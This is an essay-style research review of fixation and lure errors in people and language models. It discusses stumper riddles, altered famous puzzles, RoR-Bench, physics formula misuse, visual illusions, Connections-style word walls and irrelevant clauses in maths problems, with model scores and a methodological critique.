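*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports results from more than 400 people. On a version of the Remote Associates Test, 63% of the answers that people attributed to insight were correct, compared with 38% of those they attributed to analysis. On TriBond, which asks what three things have in common, the figures were 38% and 19%, so most of the insight answers were wrong even though they were correct twice as often as the analytic ones.

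Part of the advantage probably comes from guessing by people who work step by step. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* summarises Salvi and colleagues' explanation that an insight arrives complete or not at all, so someone still waiting for one when time runs out gives no answer. Someone working step by step can offer a half-finished answer, and many of these are wrong. If this is right, the "aha" is partly a sign that the person had finished thinking.

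It is unclear how this fits with Metcalfe's finding that people felt warm before wrong answers. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* suggests that the tasks or the rating scales may explain the difference. Timing may also matter, since people feel warmth before they have an answer and an "aha" about an answer they already have.

People sometimes have an "aha" moment for a wrong answer. These false insights were hard to study because researchers could not produce them on demand. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) developed a way to induce them using semantic priming, in which people first see material related in meaning to what comes later. The feeling of insight is therefore least trustworthy where someone has had the chance to prime the solver, and an apparent insight in a language model's reasoning trace deserves the same suspicion.

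### Questions that seem impossible

In *Stumpers*, Bar-Hillel (2021) collected riddles, called stumpers, that lead people to picture a scene that rules out the answer. Most people never change the picture. One example is "Andy is Bobbie's brother, but Bobbie is not Andy's brother. How come?" The answer is that Bobbie is Andy's sister. Unlike the extinction problem, a stumper doesn't suggest a particular wrong answer, and people often can't think of any answer. It can therefore cause fixation without lure errors.

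Bar-Hillel, Noah and Frederick (2019), in *Solving stumpers, CRT and CRAT*, found that people who were good at stumpers also tended to be good at questions like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. They were not reliably better at remote associates problems. This suggests that the main difficulty in stumpers is doubting one's first picture of the situation, and that a talent for unusual associations matters less. But the finding is a correlation, and general ability may explain some of it.

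Children can apparently learn to doubt the first picture a riddle brings to mind. In *Stumped! Learning to think outside the box in 3-7-year old children*, Chu, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2025) gave 172 children nine riddles, called stumpers, and told them the intended answer after each one. Three riddles depended on what was in a container, three on whether someone was male or female, and three on whether it was dark. In one, a tall man drops a bucket from above his head and no water spills, because the bucket is empty.

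The children gave the intended answer to an average of 1.5 of the nine riddles. Within a set, though, the share of intended answers rose from 10.5% on the first riddle to 25.5% on the third. Some of this improvement may come from reusing an earlier answer, since "it was daytime" solves all three riddles about the dark.

The first riddle of each new set is a better test, because the previous answers no longer work. On these riddles, the children's success rate rose from 7.6% in the first set they met to 9.1% in the second and 14.4% in the third. They seem to have learned that such questions need a different reading, whatever it turns out to be. But the study had no comparison group that wasn't given the answers, so some of the children may just have been getting used to the game. Older children solved more riddles, but Chu and colleagues found no evidence that they learned faster.

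Five-year-olds had an advantage with the box in Tim German and Margaret Anne Defeyter's experiment because they were less attached to its usual use. They have no such advantage with stumpers, which require them to understand a story. A child who doesn't yet understand how "brother" works can hardly notice what is odd about Andy and Bobbie.

### Noticing and letting go

To escape a wrong start, a solver has to notice that it is stuck and then have a way to drop its first idea. Noticing may be the harder part when a problem is built to mislead. Representational change and progress monitoring both begin with failure, and a good lure keeps the solver from experiencing failure. The chess players who found the smothered mate never reached an impasse, so nothing pushed them to drop an assumption or try a different kind of move. Feelings of warmth and certainty don't help much either, because wrong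 answers can produce both. Such a solver needs a check that doesn't depend on how good the answer feels, such as rereading the exact wording of the question.

Getting past a wrong start takes more than learning that the first idea is wrong. The students who watched the magician show his empty hand gave up the palming explanation, but many still couldn't find the real one. A few minutes away from the problem, a change of surroundings, and practice with questions that need a second reading seem to help somewhat.

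## Famous puzzles altered so that the known answer is wrong

Rereading the exact wording is usually enough to solve a famous puzzle that has been changed to make it easy. But a solver who recognises the puzzle may be misled into giving the published answer, which a language model can recall from memory.

Since May 2024, a programmer known as cpldcpu has collected problems like this in *Misguided Attention* (2024), with contributions from others online. In one, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who are already dead, and a lever would send it towards one living person. The familiar answer, pulling the lever, would kill that person without saving anyone. In another, the solver has a 6-litre jug and a 12-litre jug and wants 6 litres of water. Some models filled the small jug, but others devised elaborate schemes, much like using Luchins's long method on a problem with a short solution.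 cpldcpu also compares these failures to the Einstellung effect.

The collection is a good source of examples but weak evidence. Contributors look for prompts that models get wrong, so a high failure rate is expected, and some items are flawed. In one item, labelled easy, two islanders call each other liars, and the solver must work out which one always lies and which always tells the truth. Exactly one of them must be lying, but it could be either. By January 2025, cpldcpu had also noted that models had steadily improved, especially since OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers.

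### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini and colleagues tested the same idea experimentally on both people and models. One of their 30 riddles offers a choice of three doors. The first leads to a fire, the second to an assassin, and the third to a lion that hasn't eaten in three years. The third door is safe because the lion must be dead. In the altered version, the first door leads to an empty room and the lion has gone only three days without food. The right answer is now the first door, but the original riddle suggests the third.

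One hundred adults from Princeton University's participant pool each answered three original riddles and three altered ones on paper, with no time limit. They got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions right, while the nine models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. Most of the people's errors on the originals came from taking the riddle literally (57.6%), while nearly all of the models' errors on the altered versions came from looking for a trick (90.8%).

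The averages hide large differences between models. These are the raw scores, together with the share of riddles that each model could recite almost word for word from the opening:

| Model (reasoning mode off) | Recited | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
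| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the originals and the worst on the altered versions, where the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 beat it by more than 20 points. Knowing a riddle by heart evidently doesn't force a model to give the old answer, even though Opus's result looks like a case of too much knowledge, as with Wiley's baseball fans. Gemini 3.1 Pro could recite just as many riddles as Opus and still got 86% of the altered versions right.

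Fascendini and colleagues measured how well each model had memorized a riddle by scoring how closely its continuation matched the real text. On average, an increase of one standard deviation in this score went with 43% higher odds of solving the original and 24% lower odds of solving the altered version. That is good evidence on the fourth test, whether a stronger lure causes more errors. The study also does fairly well on the third test, since most errors came from looking for a trick.

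The comparison without the lure is weaker because memory also helps the models on the originals, and the study had no equally simple questions without a riddle's story. Inability is still an unlikely explanation for most of the failures, since models that couldn't answer questions this simple would be of little use for other tasks. In another altered riddle, for example, a horse is tied up with a 5-metre rope and its food is 3 metres away, and the question is how it reached the food.

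Two more important limits are that reasoning mode was off for every model and that the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The models therefore had little chance to notice and correct mistakes. The 50.7% measures their quick answers and may not reflect how they would perform with reasoning on.

The comparison with people is also limited. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who said they already knew a riddle (8 of 600 answers). This is sensible for measuring whether people can solve riddles, but it means that the models had mostly been exposed to the originals and the people mostly hadn't. Someone who knows the lion riddle well might also pick the third door without listening to the end. People do badly on the water jar problems after enough practice with a formula, so a fair comparison would use people who know the riddles well. People also saw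 both kinds of question in one sitting and could discover that some had no trick, while the models were given each question in a fresh session.

### Trivialised puzzles and reworded controls

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) includes the kind of control that the riddle study lacks. The researchers made small edits to 97 well-known logic and mathematics puzzles so that each had an obvious answer.

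One of the original puzzles is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

Each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third. The difference between the two colours that met stays the same, and the difference between either of them and the third colour changes by 3. For every chameleon to end up one colour, the other two colours must both fall to zero, so the difference between those two must end at zero. It can only get there in steps of 3, so it must start as a multiple of 3. But the starting differences are:

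15 − 13 = 2, 17 − 15 = 2, 17 − 13 = 4

None of these is a multiple of 3, so the answer is no.

The trivialised version changes the number of purple chameleons from 13 to 15, the same as the number of yellow ones. Each purple chameleon can then meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon, so the solution doesn't require reasoning about multiples of 3.

OpenAI's o1 used remainders after division by 3 anyway. It built a version of the argument above, found that the argument no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, and concluded that the answer was yes. The answer is right, but the reasoning is invalid because failing to rule something out doesn't show that it can happen. Gemini 1.5 Pro also used remainders and got the answer wrong. Malek and colleagues call this "context corruption", meaning that a solution contains mistaken or unnecessary material from the original puzzle or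 its solution. Grading only final answers would have missed it in o1's case.

On all 97 puzzles, o3 got 87.6% of the originals and 74.2% of the trivialised versions right, a gap of 13.4 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 79.4% and 17.5%, a gap of 61.9 points. (The paper's text gives smaller gaps for both models, but they don't match its table.) The other eight models had gaps between these two. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on the originals, 93.8%, but got only 62.9% of the trivialised versions right.

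For eight of the ten models, the paper also counts how many wrong solutions contained material from the original puzzle, so the share of errors that came from the lure can be calculated. o1 got 39 trivialised puzzles wrong. In 22 of these, its solution was almost a copy of the solution to the original, and another 10 contained at least some material from it. Its lure-error share is therefore 56% on a strict count, which includes only the near-copies, and 82% on a loose count, which includes both groups. Across the eight models, the strict share runs from 28% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning off) to 60% (Gemini 2.0 Flash), and the loose share from 73% to 91%. The percentages are rough because they rest on human judgements, usually by one person per answer, but most of the errors plainly had something to do with the famous puzzle.

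The most useful part of the study is a control for which Malek and colleagues produced a third version of 64 of the puzzles, keeping the logic of the trivialised version but changing the setting and wording. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third. The answer is as obvious as before, but the text no longer looks much like the puzzle on the web.

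This matters because an original puzzle can't show whether a model is able to solve the easy version. The model may know the original's answer by heart, and the easy version requires different reasoning. The reworded version requires the same reasoning. If a model fails with the chameleons and succeeds with the football fans, the likely culprit is the resemblance to the famous puzzle. These are the percentages of correct answers:

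| Model | Reasoning mode | Original | Trivialised | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | off | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | yes | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | yes | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Every model did better on the reworded versions than on the trivialised ones, including two models that the table leaves out. The gaps range from 5 points for o3 to 19 for GPT-4o. On the trivialised puzzles, o1 scored 27 points lower than on the originals, and rewording recovered only 9 of those points. Either the reworded puzzles still resembled the originals closely enough to mislead o1, or it had other problems with easy questions.

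Even these smaller gaps are probably inflated by the way the team built the dataset. Puzzle writers were told to check that large models still failed each trivialised puzzle, and to try again if the models solved it. The reworded puzzles were filtered the opposite way, and the team kept one only if the model that reworded it could solve it. Both filters widen the gap, but they probably don't explain all of GPT-4o's 19 points. For o3, the 5-point gap is about three puzzles out of 64, and o3 did slightly better on the trivialised puzzles than on the originals, so there is little sign that it was fixated on this subset.

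### Warnings, examples and impossible questions

A model might give the old answer because it mistakes the altered word for a typo. An experimenter can at least tell the model that there is no typo. Whether assuming one would be reasonable is discussed in *Three explanations of the errors*.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses altered problems in RoR-Bench, a set of Chinese problems at about primary-school level, with 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with images. In one original text problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the solver works out when they meet. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet.

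The models scored an average of 52 points lower on the altered problems than on the original text problems. o1 did best on the altered problems, scoring 29.9%, down from 86.1% on the originals, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%. Reasoning mode made little difference. On the altered problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1% with it and 26.8% without, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 23.8% with it and 21.4% without. These two comparisons are especially useful because each tests the same model both ways. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

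The warning stated that the problems were correct as written and that the model should follow their literal meaning. It raised scores on the altered problems by only about 5 points on average, though o1 gained 11. It also lowered scores on the originals by about 3 points on average, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's fell from 81.9% to 44.4%. With the warning, models often became too strict about wording. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, they questioned what "fair" meant and gave no definite answer.

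Yan and colleagues also tried giving nine of the models solved examples:

- One altered problem with its solution added an average of 3.8 points.
- Five altered problems with their solutions added 10.3 points.
- The original problem with its solution added 5.2 points.
- The original problem, its solution and the warning together added 12.5 points.

Even with the last of these, o1 reached only 49.4%. Luchins's warning "Don't be blind" seems to have helped people more than any of these helped models of that generation.

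The models did worst on 32 altered text problems that have no solution, like the one with the cars. None scored above 15% on these without help. Adding the warning and an example of another unsolvable problem raised GPT-4.5's score from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 3% to 11%. The models may fail because they have learned to always produce an answer, since most textbook questions have one, rather than because they remember a particular puzzle. In that case, they would also fail on unfamiliar unsolvable problems.

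RoR-Bench has several gaps as evidence of fixation. The team chose original problems that leading models could already solve, which makes a drop in score on the altered versions more likely. There are no controls that reword a problem without changing its answer, and the main results don't distinguish giving the original problem's answer from making other mistakes. The benchmark shows that small changes to a problem can sharply lower a model's score and that a general warning recovers little of the loss, but it provides less evidence about why.

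### Changes that shouldn't matter

Changing a puzzle in any way might cause some of the errors. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, using a problem that has no trick. Alice has, say, three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too.

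GPT-4 was right almost every time with one set of numbers of brothers and sisters and almost never with another, even though changing the numbers doesn't make the problem harder. The success rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also varied widely. Averaged over four sets of numbers, these three models got between 48% and 59% right, and most of the others stayed below 40%. Asking models to think carefully didn't remove the swings.

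Nezhurina and colleagues controlled well for the possibility that models lacked the skills the problem requires. They kept the same family but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer as the original problem. Even models that almost always failed the original generally did well on all of these questions. They could handle the family relations and the addition, but they didn't reliably combine the two.

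This passes the first of the four tests but isn't clearly fixation. The tempting mistake is presumably to forget Alice, but a model could do that just as easily with any numbers, so it can't explain why some numbers lead to much worse results than others. If a harmless change of numbers can lower a model's accuracy from nearly 100% to nearly zero, then in studies of altered puzzles, a drop after a meaningful change isn't necessarily due to the old answer.

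The problem then became well known itself. Its creators published it in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, solved it almost every time. But the model did badly on a new version that mentioned both Alice and her brother Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the published problem had got into its training data. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem, and its accuracy on most variations of the original rose from almost zero to almost 100%, but it still did poorly on the new version. Leakage could therefore explain the pattern, although a month is little time for a new puzzle to get into a model's training data.

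Some reasoning models did better. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%, but both models' scores still varied widely. o3-mini and o1-preview averaged more than 70% across three versions, and their scores varied much less.

### Familiar formulas in the wrong place

Many people want computers to do scientific calculations, where a familiar formula can be as misleading as a familiar riddle. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (Ran, Zhang et al., November 2026) presents matched problems about 72 physical mechanisms, mostly in the atmosphere. The versions of each problem differ by a single sentence. The standard formula works in one version, but in another the conditions have changed so that it no longer does.

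For example, more carbon dioxide in the air traps more heat. For a small increase, the extra heat is roughly proportional to the extra gas. If the concentration doubles from 280 parts per million, the proportional formula gives 5.35 watts per square metre. But the effect weakens as the gas builds up, and the correct formula uses a logarithm:

5.35 × ln(560 ÷ 280) = 5.35 × 0.693 = 3.71 watts per square metre

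Across 16 set-ups of open-weight models, accuracy was 13 to 57 percentage points lower when the standard formula didn't apply. With reasoning off, the accuracy of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M3 fell by 12 to 32 points. Between 32% and 69% of the open-weight models' wrong answers were within 2% of the standard formula's answer. Random errors would rarely be that close, so this is a fairly clean measure of the share of errors that came from using the standard formula.

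Ran and colleagues also accounted for the possibility that any change to a problem lowers accuracy. In a separate set of 54 textbook problems, they compared changes that made the usual method fail with changes that left it valid. Accuracy fell 12.7 points more when the usual method failed. The uncertainty range is wide, from about 4 to 21 points, but it excludes zero. So the usual method does cause errors beyond those caused by editing a problem.

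It is less clear how much of the failure is due to fixation and how much to ignorance. Warning models that the standard formula didn't hold recovered only 0.7 to 8.4 points, while giving them the right formula closed most of the gap. This seems to suggest that many models didn't know the right formula or couldn't recall it. If so, they weren't fixated on the familiar method in any interesting sense, because they had no alternative.

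But DeepSeek V4 Flash clearly had trouble choosing the right formula as well as knowing it. On 17 of the mechanisms, it got 23% right without help, 97% when the prompt contained the right formula, and 54% when the prompt contained a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one. Some of the failures with the handbook may come from having to search a long list.

Noticing that a formula fails didn't help much either. When the researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Flash whether the standard formula held, it said no for 32% of the problems where it didn't hold and for 6% of those where it did, so it could tell them apart to some extent. But when it then got a problem wrong, it gave the standard formula's value about as often after rejecting the formula (53%) as after accepting it (52%). By contrast, the students who saw that the magician's hand was empty at least stopped proposing that he had palmed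 the card.

Reasoning mode may solve much of this for the best models. Ran and colleagues tested leading models on 46 further problems in which the standard method fails. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 scored 78.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 71.0%. Every leading model tested with reasoning on scored 97% to 99%. Reasoning didn't consistently narrow the gap for the open-weight models on the main set.

Malek's team tested trivialised puzzles with reasoning on, but the newest models they used were o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from spring 2025. The riddle study included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but ran them without reasoning. None of the studies described here tested altered riddles or logic puzzles on the strongest models of late 2026 with reasoning on. Given the physics results and how well o3 did, those models would probably fail far less often.

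### Illusions without illusion

Models that accept images can make the same kind of mistake with optical illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. If the picture is altered so that one line really is much longer, a model may still answer that the lines are equal.

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) took ten famous illusions and made a version of each without the illusion, such as arrows of very different lengths, or an ordinary duck in place of the drawing that can be either a duck or a rabbit. He showed the pictures to eight models in December 2024. The three leading models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, recognised most of the real illusions but also reported an illusion in most of the pictures that had none.

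When Ullman added the words "In the following visual illusion" to the question, the same three models reported illusions in all or nearly all of the altered pictures. The stronger lure may have caused the additional errors, but the added words were also false, so the models may simply have trusted them. The leading models also reported illusions in some of the controls, which were plain pictures meant to check that the models could compare two lengths or two shades. With ten illusions and unreliable controls, the study shows that models make this mistake but does not establish how often.

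RoR-Bench reports a similar result for its image problems, many of which use famous visual effects. GPT-4.5 fell from 91.2% on the originals to 17.9% on the altered versions, and o1 fell from 90.2% to 18.6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning off, fell less, from 57.5% to 33.7%. Yan and colleagues read the replies and found that the OpenAI models were much more likely to name the famous effect behind the picture. This helped on the originals and presumably hurt on the altered versions.

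In March 2026, Wang and Wang reported in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* that models still overwhelmingly treated classic illusions as real, whether or not someone had altered the image. To correct this, they gave models simple tools for drawing on the picture, cropping it and comparing parts side by side, so that the models could measure the lines in the illusion before answering.

Watanabe (2026) ran the most recent test, reported in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. He drew 300 new pictures based on 25 illusions, including control versions without the parts that cause the illusion, and collected 460,800 answers with reasoning on and off.

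The wording of the question greatly affected the answers. When Watanabe asked for the physical facts, such as which line is actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. Haiku gave it 3% of the time with reasoning and 13% without. When he asked how the picture looked, the models gave illusory answers again, and kept doing so even after he had told them the truth. But the two lines do look unequal to people, so "the top one" can be a good answer to a question about appearance.

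The control pictures are the real test of fixation, because they shouldn't look illusory to anyone. The models did well on most of them, but on five figures they gave the illusory answer at least 90% of the time, with reasoning on or off. One was the Kanizsa triangle, in which three discs with wedges cut out seem to mark the corners of a triangle. Watanabe turned the wedges outwards so that no triangle appears, but the models still reported one. Another was the Fraser spiral, a set of circles that looks like a spiral because the circles are drawn with a twisted pattern. Without the twist they look like plain circles, but both models still called them a spiral.

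## Red herrings placed in the problem text

Lures in a problem's text are easier to remove than lures in a model's memory, so studies that use textual lures can make better comparisons than studies of altered riddles, but few textual-lure studies take full advantage of this.

### The connecting wall

The sixteen clues on an *Only Connect* wall have only one correct arrangement. This is one of the show's walls with the clues in their proper groups:

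| Link | Clues |
|---|---|
| English playwrights | Bolt, Bond, Churchill, Coward |
| Swimming ... | Costume, Gala, Goggles, Pool |
| ... boots | Chelsea, Cowboy, Gum, Snow |
| American basketball teams | Celtics, Heat, Magic, Thunder |

Contestants see the clues mixed together. Thunder, Heat, Snow and Bolt look like a weather group, but grouping them leaves only two basketball teams, three playwrights and three kinds of boots, so the other twelve clues no longer form three groups.

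In 2023, Alavi Naeini and colleagues gave 494 walls to GPT-4. With no solved examples in the prompt (a "zero-shot" test), it solved 6 of them, while the contestants who faced the same walls on television solved 285. GPT-4 found 239 of the 1,976 groups in those walls, and the contestants found 1,405. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 used in the test had no reasoning mode, and the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step working.

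GPT-4's low score could have several causes besides the red herrings. The contestants play in teams of three and learn at once whether a group is right, whereas GPT-4 had to submit all four groups together. Many clues also depend on British culture, with groups such as English cricket captains and *Doctor Who* companions.

To find out how much the red herrings contributed, the researchers built two easier sets of walls. For the first, they kept one group from each wall and replaced the other three with groups from three different walls. For the second, they made new groups from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. These are GPT-4's zero-shot results:

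| Set | Walls solved (of 494) | Groups found (of 1,976) |
|---|---|---|
| Original walls | 6 | 239 |
| Groups swapped between walls | 59 | 595 |
| Simple word categories | 471 | 1,926 |

The swapped walls are the cleaner comparison because they use the same kind of material. A solver still has to know that Bolt was a playwright, but Bolt probably no longer shares a wall with Thunder, Heat and Snow. The accuracy gap is about 11 percentage points for whole walls and 18 for groups. The group figure is more informative because a solver who misplaces one clue spoils two groups and fails the whole wall.

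Even this match isn't perfect, because the researchers drew the new groups at random. Some swapped walls will contain accidental red herrings, and the two sets may not contain exactly the same groups. But both models consistently solved more of the swapped walls. GPT-4 solved between 3 and 7 original walls and between 55 and 68 swapped ones, depending on how many solved examples the prompt contained. GPT-3.5 solved at most 2 original walls and between 5 and 17 swapped ones.

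The jump from 59 to 471 is harder to interpret because the third set removes both the remaining red herrings and most of the specialist knowledge, so we can't tell how much each change helped. One of its WordNet groups is "gibe, shaft, jibe, barb", all words for a cutting remark. A solver needs a good vocabulary to see this, but doesn't need to know the names of snooker players or radio presenters. The high score does show that GPT-4 could follow the instructions and sort sixteen words into four groups. Oddly, its score on this set fell to 279 when the prompt included three solved examples, while GPT-3.5's rose from 337 to 415.

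A separate task suggests that GPT-4 lacked much of the knowledge it needed. The researchers showed it the correct groups and asked only for the links, so red herrings could no longer make it sort the clues wrongly. Contestants named about 80% of the links. GPT-4 matched the official wording less than 15% of the time, and its best scores on two looser measures were 41 and 45 out of 100. These figures aren't exactly comparable, since "Made from rubber" doesn't count as an exact match for "Made of rubber", but differences in wording are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

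The red herrings probably caused some of GPT-4's failures but not most. It still missed 70% of the groups on the swapped walls, where few red herrings remained.

It is also unclear whether the red herrings caused fixation. Alavi Naeini and colleagues tested a much simpler program called E5, which turns each word into a list of numbers so that words with related meanings have similar lists. A sorting procedure then groups the most similar words. Nothing in this process resembles having an idea and failing to abandon it, yet E5 went from 89 correct groups on the original walls to 249 on the swapped ones, a larger proportional gain than GPT-4's. Red herrings make a wall harder for any solver that relies on similarity, even if it doesn't get stuck on a particular wrong group.

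Looking at the wrong groups would help to settle this. In one wall, a version of E5 made a lure error by putting "Shop" with words that follow "Photo", when it belonged with slang for "betray". But the scores don't distinguish lure errors from others, and some of GPT-4's wrong groups had nothing to do with a lure. When the prompt contained three solved examples, 6.6% of its groups included clues that weren't on the wall, and formatting errors were also common.

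### New York Times Connections

*The New York Times* launched Connections, a daily puzzle in the same format, in June 2023. One puzzle includes Likes, Followers, Shares and Insults, which look like things people get on social media but belong to three different groups. Followers belongs with Sheep and Lemmings (conformists), Shares belongs with Stocks, and Likes and Insults are both meanings of "digs".

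In *Connecting the Dots*, Samadarshi, Mustafa and colleagues (2024) tested five models, none with a reasoning mode, on 438 of these puzzles. The prompt included three solved puzzles, some tips and an instruction to explain the reasoning. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 18% of the puzzles completely and found no correct group in about 20%. Mistral Large 2 found no correct group in 42%.

Human novices also found the puzzles hard. Twelve of them attempted 100 puzzles between them, with one try at each, as the models had. They found an average of 1.37 groups per puzzle, compared with Claude's 1.52 on the same puzzles, but completely solved slightly more puzzles than Claude did. Five regular players did much better than Claude on another 50 puzzles.

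As with the walls, red herrings were only part of the difficulty. Three linguists sorted the groups by the knowledge needed to solve them. About 60% mainly required knowing how words relate in meaning, and the models did relatively well on those. They did worse on groups of phrases, and on groups like Book, Gram, In and Tube, which are the endings of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube. A solver who misses that link will fail even if no other clue is misleading.

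Scores then rose quickly. Lech Mazur made his own Connections test with 267 puzzles, each given with three prompts and in both upper and lower case. In an early round, apparently from the first half of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo came first with 31.0 and Claude 3 Opus second with 27.3. No other model reached 18. A later, extended version adds trick words to make the puzzles harder. By late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which reasons before it answers, had scored 96.8% on this version.

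On 20 June 2026, The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) put GLM-5.2 at the top of a Connections table with 92.7, just ahead of Sherlock Think Alpha with 92.5. The table is labelled "Older Models" and the newsletter doesn't describe the puzzles, so the 92.7 isn't evidence that scores have fallen since Gemini's 96.8%.

These tests differ in their puzzles and prompts, so the rise from 18% to 96.8% isn't an exact measure of progress. Some of the rise may also come from memory, because websites publish the answers every day and a model may have seen them in training. Adding trick words only partly prevents this, since a model that remembers the four groups can ignore them. But a rise this large must be mostly real, and by the end of 2025 the puzzle was nearly useless for telling the best models apart.

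### Resistance or search

Near-perfect scores could mean that newer models don't fall for red herrings, or that they fall for them at first and then have enough time to find the mistake.

The format makes mistakes easy to find. Sixteen words contain 1,820 possible groups of four, and the number of ways to sort all of them into four groups is

16! ÷ (4!⁴ × 4!) = 2,627,625

The 4!⁴ is there because the order of words within a group doesn't matter, and the last 4! because the order of the groups doesn't either. No model writes out all 2.6 million arrangements or needs to, since it can propose a group that looks right, try to sort the remaining twelve words, and go back if they don't fit. In the wall with the playwrights, anyone who tries the weather group and then counts the remaining basketball teams will notice that something is wrong.

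A model with reasoning mode on can try many groupings in its reasoning trace before it answers. GPT-4 in 2023 had to write the first group before working out the other three, and if that group was wrong, at least one of the others had to be wrong too. Reasoning therefore seems likely to have contributed much of the improvement, along with greater knowledge.

Trick words weaken this check because a solver can no longer assume that every leftover word belongs to a group. If a puzzle has four extra words, there are 4,845 ways to choose which four to leave out, which brings the number of possible arrangements to about 12.7 billion. A solver who groups four words wrongly may also take longer to notice, because the words that no longer fit could be the extras. This makes Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score on the extended version more impressive, but checking still helps because the correct solution must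 contain four complete groups.

Comparing the length of a current model's reasoning traces on original and swapped puzzles could separate the two explanations. The traces should be about equally long if red herrings no longer mislead the model, but longer on the originals if they mislead it at first and it then recovers, much as Ellis and Reingold's students took longer over anagrams that already spelled a word.

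The distinction matters less to someone who only wants the right answer. The chess grandmasters also noticed the smothered mate first before finding a better solution, and nobody would call them fixated. But if a model escapes lures by checking, it may do worse when it has less time to reason, or when a problem has no equivalent of the leftover words to reveal the mistake.

### Distraction and fixation

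Mathematics problems can easily include numbers that the solution doesn't need. The best-known example is from GSM-NoOp, a 2024 test by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have?

44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190

Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185, including o1-mini, an early reasoning model. The size of the kiwis has no bearing on how many there are. ("NoOp" is short for "no operation", since the extra clause calls for none.)

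An answer of 185 is a lure error because the clause about small kiwis suggests it. An answer of 172, reached because the longer problem led the model to make a mistake in the addition, would be a different kind of failure. Distraction is any increase in a solver's errors caused by added material, whereas fixation is going wrong because of what that material suggests.

Most studies of irrelevant material report only the total drop in accuracy, but an experimenter who records the wrong answers can split it in two:

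accuracy gap = increase in lure errors + increase in other errors

Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 problems right without the extra clauses and 75 with them. Of the 5 errors without the clauses, 1 matches the lure's answer, and of the 25 errors with them, 16 do. A solver can arrive at the lure's answer by accident, so the 1 is subtracted from the 16. The clauses have therefore added 15 lure errors and 5 others, and fixation accounts for about 15 of the 20 points lost.

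This method can miss fixation like that of Beda and Smith's students, who did worse after learning red herrings but almost never gave one as an answer. Researchers can detect such fixation by adding a neutral version of the problem, with the same length and numbers as the misleading one but no suggestive content. If performance drops from the plain version to the neutral one, the drop is due to distraction. Any further drop on the misleading version is due to what the extra material suggests, even if the wrong answers vary.

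### Irrelevant facts in school mathematics

In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to primary-school word problems that the models of the time could otherwise solve, and accuracy fell sharply. They varied whether the sentence was on the topic of the problem, whether it mentioned the same people, and whether its number was plausible in size. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped.

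Mirzadeh and colleagues reported performance drops of up to 65% on GSM-NoOp. The result is hard to check because they did not release the problems. They also compared the misleading problems with ordinary ones instead of neutral ones, so the drops could combine distraction and fixation.

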